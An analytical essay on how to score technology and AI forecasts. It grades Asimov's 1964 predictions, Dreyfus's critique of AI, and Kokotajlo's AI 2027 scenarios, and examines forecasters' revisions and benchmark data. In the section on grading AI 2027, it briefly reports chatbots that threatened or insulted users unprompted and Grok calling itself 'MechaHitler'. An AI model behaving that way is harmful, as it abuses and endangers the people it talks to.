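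| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Correct among difficult forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

If the ambiguous forecasts count as misses, the rates fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. The order stays the same, so the comparison between writers is more reliable than any of the percentages. Most of the forecasts had no date. Arb assigned these the average time horizon of the same author's dated forecasts, which makes it hard to call any of them late.

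The difficulty ratings are the closest thing to a baseline in any of these studies, and they show that many of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would invent time travel. But the raters had to guess, sixty years later, what had seemed obvious in 1950 or 1964. Ambiguous wording also affected the scores. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Sputnik launched eight years later, but Arb marked the prediction wrong because its rater took it to mean travel for the masses.

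Karnofsky thinks the three writers did about as well as a thoughtful person might at any unfamiliar task, and uses this to argue that forecasts of advanced AI deserve to be taken seriously. He commissioned the study with that argument in mind, though he chose the writers before seeing their scores. He mentions two other studies of old forecasts, which found 76% and 37% of them correct, and says such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were, a limitation that also applies to his own table.

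### What readers remembered from Asimov's essay

On 16 August 1964 the New York Times published *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964). Asimov had toured that summer's fair in New York, and in the essay he guessed what a fair would show fifty years later. The essay spread widely online in the first days of 2014. Smithsonian magazine's *What Isaac Asimov Thought 2014 Would Look Like* called a few of the predictions "nearly spot-on". The Appendix's *How the Space Age Imagined 2014* (2014) found that Asimov's predictions really failed only on the future of work. But Asimov also predicted underground suburban houses, cars that travel on jets of compressed air, and colonists on the Moon.

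Several of Asimov's celebrated hits were hardly forecasts. Smithsonian magazine's list begins with his prediction that freezers would hold complete, half-prepared lunches and dinners, but Americans had already been buying frozen TV dinners for ten years. Texas Public Radio (2014) recalled his belief that machines would translate Russian into English, but he was describing a demonstration he had seen at IBM's exhibit that summer.

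Asimov's prediction about the telephone is harder to score. He wrote that people would see the person they called, and would also use the screen to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky thinks this would have been impressive even in 2004. But AT&T was showing a working video telephone at the same fair, so only the documents and books went beyond what a visitor could already try there.

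Asimov's population forecast shows what a baseline can do. He predicted 6.5 billion people in the world and 350 million in the United States. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) says he came very close to the actual figures of about 7.1 billion and 317 million. His own essay contains the material for a simpler forecast. It gives a world population of about 3 billion, doubling every 40 years, and continuing that for fifty years gives

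3 billion × 2^(50/40) ≈ 7.1 billion

It also says that the American population was 191 million and growing by one person every 11 seconds. At that rate, it would grow by 143 million in fifty years, to 334 million. In both cases, someone who took Asimov's numbers and assumed the rate would stay the same would have made a more accurate forecast than he did. He had expected birth control to slow the world's population growth more than it did.

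Scientific American also identifies forecasts of things that people could build in 2014 but mostly hadn't. A simple tally handles these badly. For instance, Asimov had put moving walkways in city centres, but airports were where they were found. He was right about the function but not the setting, so a scorer who asks whether the machine exists will record a hit, and one who asks whether people use it as described will record a miss.

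Readers also picked out the correct predictions that matched the interests of their own time. As The Appendix observes, the essay circulated in 2014 partly because it seemed to foresee Google's self-driving cars and LED lights, which people were already excited about. Someone reading it in 1990 would have had no reason to single out the cars.

### Verdicts that went out of date

Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 paper has had at least three reputations. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers had early successes with simple tasks and wrongly concluded that harder ones differed only in complexity. He described three human abilities that he thought no digital program could reproduce:

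- Fringe consciousness, a background awareness that guides attention. A strong chess player notices which part of the board matters without examining every piece.
- Telling what is essential in a situation from what is accidental.
- Tolerating ambiguity, as when a listener follows a sentence that has several possible meanings.

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four types and thought programmers could handle two of them, because those two needed none of these abilities. He thought significant progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the brain.

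AI researchers at the time were scornful of Dreyfus. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack beat him, and the next year *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) found "nothing but muddle" in his account of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Papert mainly complained that when Dreyfus couldn't imagine how a program might do something, he concluded that no program could.

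By 2014 the judgment had reversed. Armstrong and colleagues called the paper's claims astoundingly prescient and credited Dreyfus with being right for the right reasons. He had foreseen that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that ambiguity in language would be a serious obstacle, that people recognise objects largely through unconscious processes, and that computers and people work very differently. They thought his main mistake was pushing his claims too far, since digital computers could by then beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A good example of keeping hindsight out of a verdict is their conclusion that it would have been reasonable to reject the paper in 1965, when Dreyfus was an outsider contradicting the experts.

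That verdict is itself now old. The journal accepted the paper in April 2013, a year before publishing it and four years before the transformer was introduced. Schuering and Schmid write in *What Can Computers Do Now?* that AI has since exceeded even optimistic forecasts and that computers can process images and text at human level. Language models running on digital chips routinely identify which meaning of an ambiguous sentence a person intends. Dreyfus's claim that digital computers could not do this looked correct in 2014 but has since proved wrong.

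His claim about mechanism has lasted better. The programs that succeeded don't work through hand-written rules of the kind he was criticising. In a 1988 essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, distinguished researchers who manipulated symbols from those who simulated networks of neurons. The 1965 paper had blurred that distinction by talking about digital computers. It would be generous to call neural networks the "entirely different sort" of computer he was waiting for, because the difference is in the software and he had asked for a different machine. In *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, Martin and Williams still find it instructive to compare the newest systems with his critique.

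Dreyfus's case shows why a verdict on a claim of impossibility always needs a date. A claim that a machine will never do something can hold for fifty years and then fail for good, while an undated promise that a machine will do something can look like a failure for decades and then come true. So as AI improves, verdicts on undated forecasts can only shift against the pessimists and toward the optimists. The verdict on a forecast whose deadline has passed doesn't change.

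Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed the tasks listed in the Dartmouth proposal. In late 2026, that is no longer true of language or problem-solving, though a panel might still disagree about whether machines improve themselves. But the organisers also expected a significant advance in one summer, and later progress has not made that forecast any less wrong.

The same paper used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as its example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. It argued that if building AI was about as hard, AI timelines needed much wider margins. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, so the paper's description of it as unsolved is out of date. The point that such dates are hard to predict has held up very well, since the AI researchers in the survey that Todd reviews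 had expected AI to take decades to solve a problem of that class.

The comparison with AI has aged differently. Armstrong and colleagues treated the proof and the building of AI as separate problems that might each have to wait for a new idea, but AI that could help with the proof came first. Much of the progress in AI had come from what they called grind, such as larger models and longer training, and the resulting AI then helped with a problem they had picked because it needed insight. Hardly anyone was planning on that in 2014, although it will probably soon seem obvious.

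### A score sheet for Asimov's 2014

The sheet below illustrates the method with eight claims from Asimov's essay. The marks come from one rater, but a proper scoring would use several. A claim counts as true if it was true in the United States within five years of 2014, a tenth of the 50 years the forecast covered. A mechanism "existed" if somebody had a working example in 1964. The last column shows whether a forecast of "nothing changes" would have been right.

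| Claim for 2014 | Came true? | Mechanism in 1964 | Setting in 1964 | "Nothing changes" right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers see each other and read documents on the phone's screen | Yes | Existed: video telephone | Existed: personal calls | No |
| Engineers put much effort into cars that drive themselves | Yes | Partly: computers, but too big for a car | Existed: private cars | No |
| Robots exist but are neither common nor very good | Weakly yes | Partly: the same computers | Not stated | Yes |
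| A kitchen unit cooks a breakfast ordered the night before | Weakly no: coffee only | Existed: timers and electric cookers | Existed: family kitchen | Yes |
| Household appliances run on radioisotope batteries | No | Existed: on satellites | Existed: homes | Yes |
| Road vehicles float on compressed air | No | Existed: hovercraft | Existed: road travel | Yes |
| All high-school students learn computer languages | No | Existed: Fortran | Existed: high schools | Yes |
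| Machines do nearly every routine job better than people | No | Not stated | New: enforced leisure | Yes |

The baseline forecast, "nothing changes", gets six of the eight claims right, and Asimov gets three, counting the weak one. This baseline will often win on a list of bold forecasts, because most bold forecasts fail. But it would not have helped a telephone company plan for 2014. Eight claims are little evidence, but any foresight Asimov showed is in the first two rows, where he was right and the baseline was wrong.

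The columns for mechanism and setting don't separate his hits from his misses. The video telephone and the hovercraft both existed in 1964, but only one developed as he expected. The last row has the only new setting, a society of enforced leisure. No such society existed in 1964, but people already feared one, and RAND's automation panel was discussing it that year.

Other raters would mark some of these claims differently. Robot vacuum cleaners had sold in the millions by 2014, so a rater who counts them as robots could say that robots were already common and mark the third claim false.

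## Judging forecasts made in the 2020s

Nobody can yet say whether AI 2027 is right, because most of its story takes place in 2027. But readers can already check its early chapters against events, along with nearly all of "What 2026 Looks Like". Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" alone in 2021 and AI 2027 with four colleagues in 2025. Both use much the same method, so where the stories differ, the years between them are a likely reason.

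In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then one of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued this way to 2026. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) worked forward in the same way until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and did it again. They also drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

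### Two stories by the same forecaster

| | "What 2026 Looks Like" (August 2021) | AI 2027 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Chat, run errands online, persuade voters | Write code, do AI research, hack |
| Mechanism | Language models that call on one another, trained on games | Far larger training runs, practice at coding and web browsing |
| Setting | Propaganda and censorship divide the internet | One American company races its rivals and China |
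| Already there that year | GPT-3, game-playing programs, rows over moderation, a chip shortage | Early agents, coding assistants, giant data centres, limits on chip exports |

The first story is full of details from 2021. It opens with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "finally obsolete". Campaigners use AI to overcome vaccine hesitancy, Russia's Internet Research Agency expands its online propaganda, and an aside quotes a spokesperson for President Biden on banning people from social networks. Kamala Harris, vice president when Kokotajlo was writing, wins the 2024 presidential election. By 2026 the internet is divided into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and most people stay inside one.

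The AI companion forecast for 2026 also plays video games with its owner, because AI was best known for games when the forecast was written. Kokotajlo told Collier that some rough arithmetic would have ruled this out. To play most games, a model has to process a constant stream of images, which is expensive, and few customers would pay more for it.

Other parts of the story owe less to the AI products sold in 2021. The story's models write notes to themselves before answering, and by 2025 its developers have lost interest in making models bigger and prefer to let them run longer, both of which happened.

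*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, although its totals row lists 8 partly right and 6 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 claims about 2022 to 7 of 16 about 2024. The scorer had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, which fits the list of borrowings above. But one person did the scoring in about an hour, mostly from intuition, and then changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo.

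AI 2027 draws just as much on the year it was written. Its chapter on mid-2025 compares the new agents with Operator, which OpenAI had released that January. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds the largest data centres in the world and plans a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent, a name that recalls DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose cheap and capable model had alarmed American investors in January 2025. In the 2021 story, companies sell AI to the public and political camps use it to sway people, whereas OpenBrain mainly wants AI to do the company's own research.

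The setting of the first story aged worst, and the setting of the second already shows problems too. In the chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a priority. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded, judged this chapter more of a miss, though it said it had no expertise on China. The chapter's technical estimate again held up better than its politics. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the group's own check found a gap of about seven months.

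### How the authors grade AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo measured how fast events moved compared with the story in AI 2027. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so by this measure events moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

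Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 predictions, grouped them by subject and averaged the groups. This gave a score of 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, and their headline figure in February 2026 was about 65%. Without grouping, the mean of the 15 predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the groups because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central than what AI could do. That choice is defensible, but it affects the score more than any later revision.

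A pace can be turned into a date:

expected date = start + (date in the story − start) / pace

The story starts in April 2025. AI automates all coding at the beginning of 2027, 21 months later, and reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans, by the end of that year, at 33 months. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

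A July 2026 note added to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raised its estimate of AI progress to about 75% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, based on a preliminary analysis. In August the AI Futures Project gave 70% to 90%. The August grading covered different predictions, so these figures aren't proof that AI had sped up. It left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by then, but it reached only 74.5%. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed, but it makes the earlier and later scores hard to compare.

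Two of the scores also depend on corrections the authors made after publication. The graph of task lengths that accompanied AI 2027 contained an error. AI's ability to complete long coding tasks grew at 66% of the pace predicted by the published curve, and at 104% of the pace predicted by a corrected one. A strict scorer would use the first figure, since readers saw the published curve in 2025. The other score is for how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo later lowered their estimate of the speed-up as of early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as the story's starting figure. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed a very low score of 17% mostly to this revision.

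Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on track. As predicted, agents were impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and useful to programmers. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, rather than three to nine as in the story. The hardest prediction to judge was that 2025 would bring no incident as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had threatened or insulted users unprompted. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had encouraged it to some extent, and a footnote in AI 2027 had excluded incidents that users caused, so the graders left the question open.

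Anyone citing the 65% should say that the authors chose the measures, grouped them and graded themselves. They did publish the full list of predictions and results, and an outside reader judged the early ones more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September. Authors who grade themselves are also not always lenient. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, lists 23 outright misses among its 69 forecasts since 2018.

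A harder problem is that a forecast made in April 2025 about June 2025 is a weak test. It helps to compare AI 2027 with a rival forecast from almost the same time, the AI Digest survey that closed in January 2025. Its respondents also overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. But they expected the leading companies to earn only about half the revenue they did, whereas AI 2027 forecast $18 billion for the top company and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. So AI 2027 made at least one successful forecast that other informed people at the time did not.

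### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode), but their median estimates were later.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, because the cumulative chance is 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029. This forecaster thinks it 70% likely that 2027 will end without AGI, and could still reasonably set a story about AGI arriving in that year.

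The difference became important when the authors revised their forecasts in the winter of 2025–26. The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and The Independent, the Daily Mirror, Inc and The Washington Post ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists mistakes in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Several exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median or a new model's output. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, roughly two and a half years.

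This account comes from the authors, who accept some of the blame. They had not reported their medians prominently in 2025, and the model's website showed results with Lifland's settings by default. The Astral Codex Ten post that introduced AI 2027 had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but a blog subtitle can do little to correct the impression given by a year in a title. They added a note about the mode to AI 2027 itself in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

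### How two forecasters moved their dates

The same clarification gives both men's medians for AGI as far back as records allow. The table adds two later updates.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown | None |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown | None |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown | None |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland: people drawn to AI safety tend to expect AI too soon |
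| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland: had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Kokotajlo: mostly public information |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's earlier date |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland: partly the company of people who expected AI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: a first version of the AI 2027 model, and high scores on a research test |
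| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work; Lifland: the finished model |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in AI 2027; Lifland: a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: the new model, adjusted for what it leaves out |
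| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Both: faster growth in task length, and new models |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Both: new methods that gave similar dates |

The first two dates are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of machines matching people by 2040, and someone had to guess a median from that. The event being forecast also changes from row to row. In November 2020 it was a "point of no return", and in 2026 it was an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Kokotajlo's move from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020 therefore reflects a change in the question as well as a change of opinion. GPT-3's release that summer may explain part of the move.

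Since August 2026 the dates have also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasters had not previously settled whether to assume this, though some already did.

### Learning or following the news

Lifland's reasons for changing his forecasts include a benchmark result, a software error and the people he was spending time with. A sceptic could say that both men followed the mood of the time, moving their forecasts later when 2025 disappointed and earlier when the models of early 2026 impressed people. A basic result in probability offers one way to check this.

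Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to AGI by the end of 2030. Next year's evidence is equally likely to raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%. The average of the two is 40%, so the forecaster is consistent. But if the forecaster expects to be at 60% next year whatever happens, there is no reason to say 40% today. In general,

probability now = average of the possible later probabilities, each weighted by its chance

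A sound forecaster's probability for a fixed event will go up and down, but nobody should be able to predict which way it will go next. If a person's forecasts for the same deadline have risen year after year, and everyone expects them to keep rising, that person has been too slow to accept some of the evidence.

The rule applies to probabilities, not median dates, and is easy to misapply. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of three years. The chance that it arrives by the end of the third is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If the first year passes without it, the chance drops to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If AI does arrive in the first year, the chance rises to 100%. The weighted average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 19% = 27.1%, which equals the original forecast, as it should. But a critic who checks the forecast in a year when AI has not yet arrived will see only the drops. Some of the drift toward later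 dates in 2025 could have arisen this way, without any error in the forecasts.

Kokotajlo's median changed ten times up to August 2026, moving earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier twice. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of two or fewer reversals would have been about 9%. That is only weak evidence against his forecasts, and the rule doesn't require the two directions to be equally likely. It allows many small moves one way if rare large moves go the other. Lifland's series turned at about the same times, but it adds little because the two men share models, evidence and a blog. Settling the matter would take hundreds of probabilities, from many forecasters, for events with fixed deadlines. Panels that question the same people repeatedly may eventually supply them.

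The reasons behind a single revision can be more informative. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. He changed the forecast partly because he now thought that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder must reliably complete tasks that take a person one year instead of three.

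A straight-line version of the calculation shows how much each change contributed. Starting from tasks of an hour and a half, it takes about 12 doublings to reach three years of work (some 6,000 hours) and 10.4 to reach one year. At 5.5 months per doubling, the lower threshold brings the date forward by nearly 9 months, and the faster doubling then brings it forward by almost 16 more. The project's real model is more complicated, and its date moved by only about 18 months, but the simple version still gives a useful sense of the proportions. The faster doubling is based on measurements, whereas the lower threshold is much closer to a reaction to the news, because it is based on how impressive Kokotajlo found Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had released that February.

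The update also gives some weight to what researchers at AI companies expect. It argues that if none of them thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good argument against it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour. This is correct, although how much it counts depends on how many would say so even if it were not possible.

In August the AI Futures Project added two further methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second has a simple form. If AI now makes programmers *u* times as fast, an automated coder corresponds to *U* times, and the gain above 1 doubles every *d* months, then

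months to go = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which give a wait of about 21 months, until the spring of 2028. The estimate of *u* is the weakest. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR itself thought was too low. With *u* = 1.2, the wait would be 33 months, a year longer.

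All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland had seen results from the simple formula before choosing some of the numbers.

Forecasters help readers when they say in advance what would change their minds. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what they would watch. If AI kept pace with the AI 2027 scenario, then by the end of 2026 the leading company would be earning $55 billion a year, and AI would reliably complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. Readers can now compare each later revision of the forecast with that list. The list doesn't cover how confident a forecaster should become, but one of the authors told a reader of the AI Futures Project blog that a year of new data should, on average, narrow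 the range of likely dates, "or else we're messing something up".

Even so, people can read the same evidence differently. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, but their forecasts for the arrival of the automated coder were still two years apart. In notes published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed much of the gap to intuition about where progress in coding agents is heading. Both forecasts date from the same month, so their timing can't explain the difference.

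### Forecasts that were too slow

The benchmarks that changed Lifland's mind in 2022 were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from high school to postgraduate level. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on these and two other benchmarks each June until 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. The forecasters were too optimistic about one of the other two, a test of whether image recognition can withstand deliberate tampering.

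The MATH result came out on the last day that counted. Had it come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high instead of far too low. The forecasters did miss a sudden jump, but a single deadline is a poor measure of their error.

Some forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt had also made a public forecast, with a list of reasons, and reviewed it in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH score reached 69.6%, a little below the middle of Steinhardt's range, and the MMLU score was a little above the middle of the range for that test. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt, but Hypermind's forecasters again put the MMLU score far too low. Steinhardt also checked the reasons and found that the list included most of the sources of improvement but missed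 the extra data that companies would use to train larger models.

Steinhardt ranked the AI experts in a separate tournament above its superforecasters, based on two benchmarks. The tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt had to judge the answers against Metaculus's forecast for that year instead of real scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions as a whole, and that simple algorithms did at least as well as both. It would be rash to conclude from MATH that one group should always be trusted over the other.

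Three years later Todd found the same kind of error on a larger scale, with superforecasters again further off than researchers. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people forecast. AI scored 40% a year early and 94% by September. Todd also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class by the end of 2027.

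Todd traces some of these misses to a mistake about how scores rise. On the kind of curve AI has been following, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who predicts scores by adding two points each time will soon make forecasts that are far too low.

Tallying misses risks counting one surprise many times. Progress sped up after 2024, so nearly everyone who had assumed a return to the older, slower trend was wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. Those misses may all come from one mistake. Forecasters also did well on subjects that benchmarks don't cover. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

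AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, while most other forecasts predicted too little, so the best guess in early 2025 lay somewhere between the two. But even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

### One source for most of the measurements

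The AI Futures Project, Todd and the expert panels all rely on METR's measurements of task length, so their agreement partly reflects a shared source. Costa (2026) examined the extent of this reliance on a shared source in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones, found that the public data could not support a forecast, and wrote about the data instead.

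The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. A forecaster who wants to know how much more AI can do for each increase in computing power needs a figure for the computing power used and a METR task length for the same system, and only seven of the 62 have both. Companies that keep their models closed mostly don't reveal the computing power they used, and none of the closed models from 2026 has an estimate. The 35 models that anyone can download have estimates, but none has a METR task length.

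Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 come from METR's programme. Costa calculates that the measurements are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally large sources. An error in METR's choice of tasks would therefore affect most of the record. The audit is one person's work, and Costa chose the systems partly because they suited the intended forecast, so these shares describe only the sample, not AI testing as a whole. Costa also credits METR with documenting its own limitations well enough to make an audit possible.

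Changes to the tests can move a forecast too. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both the original and the revised set of tasks. For each doubling of task length on the old set, the new set showed about 1.2 doublings, so the same systems appear to improve about a fifth faster on the new tasks. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, and the first reason it gave was the switch to the new set. Part of that revision therefore came from a different and possibly better way of measuring, rather than from progress in AI since January.

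The size of that part is uncertain because, with seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.02, which would hardly matter, to 1.39. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems measured with both sets of tasks.
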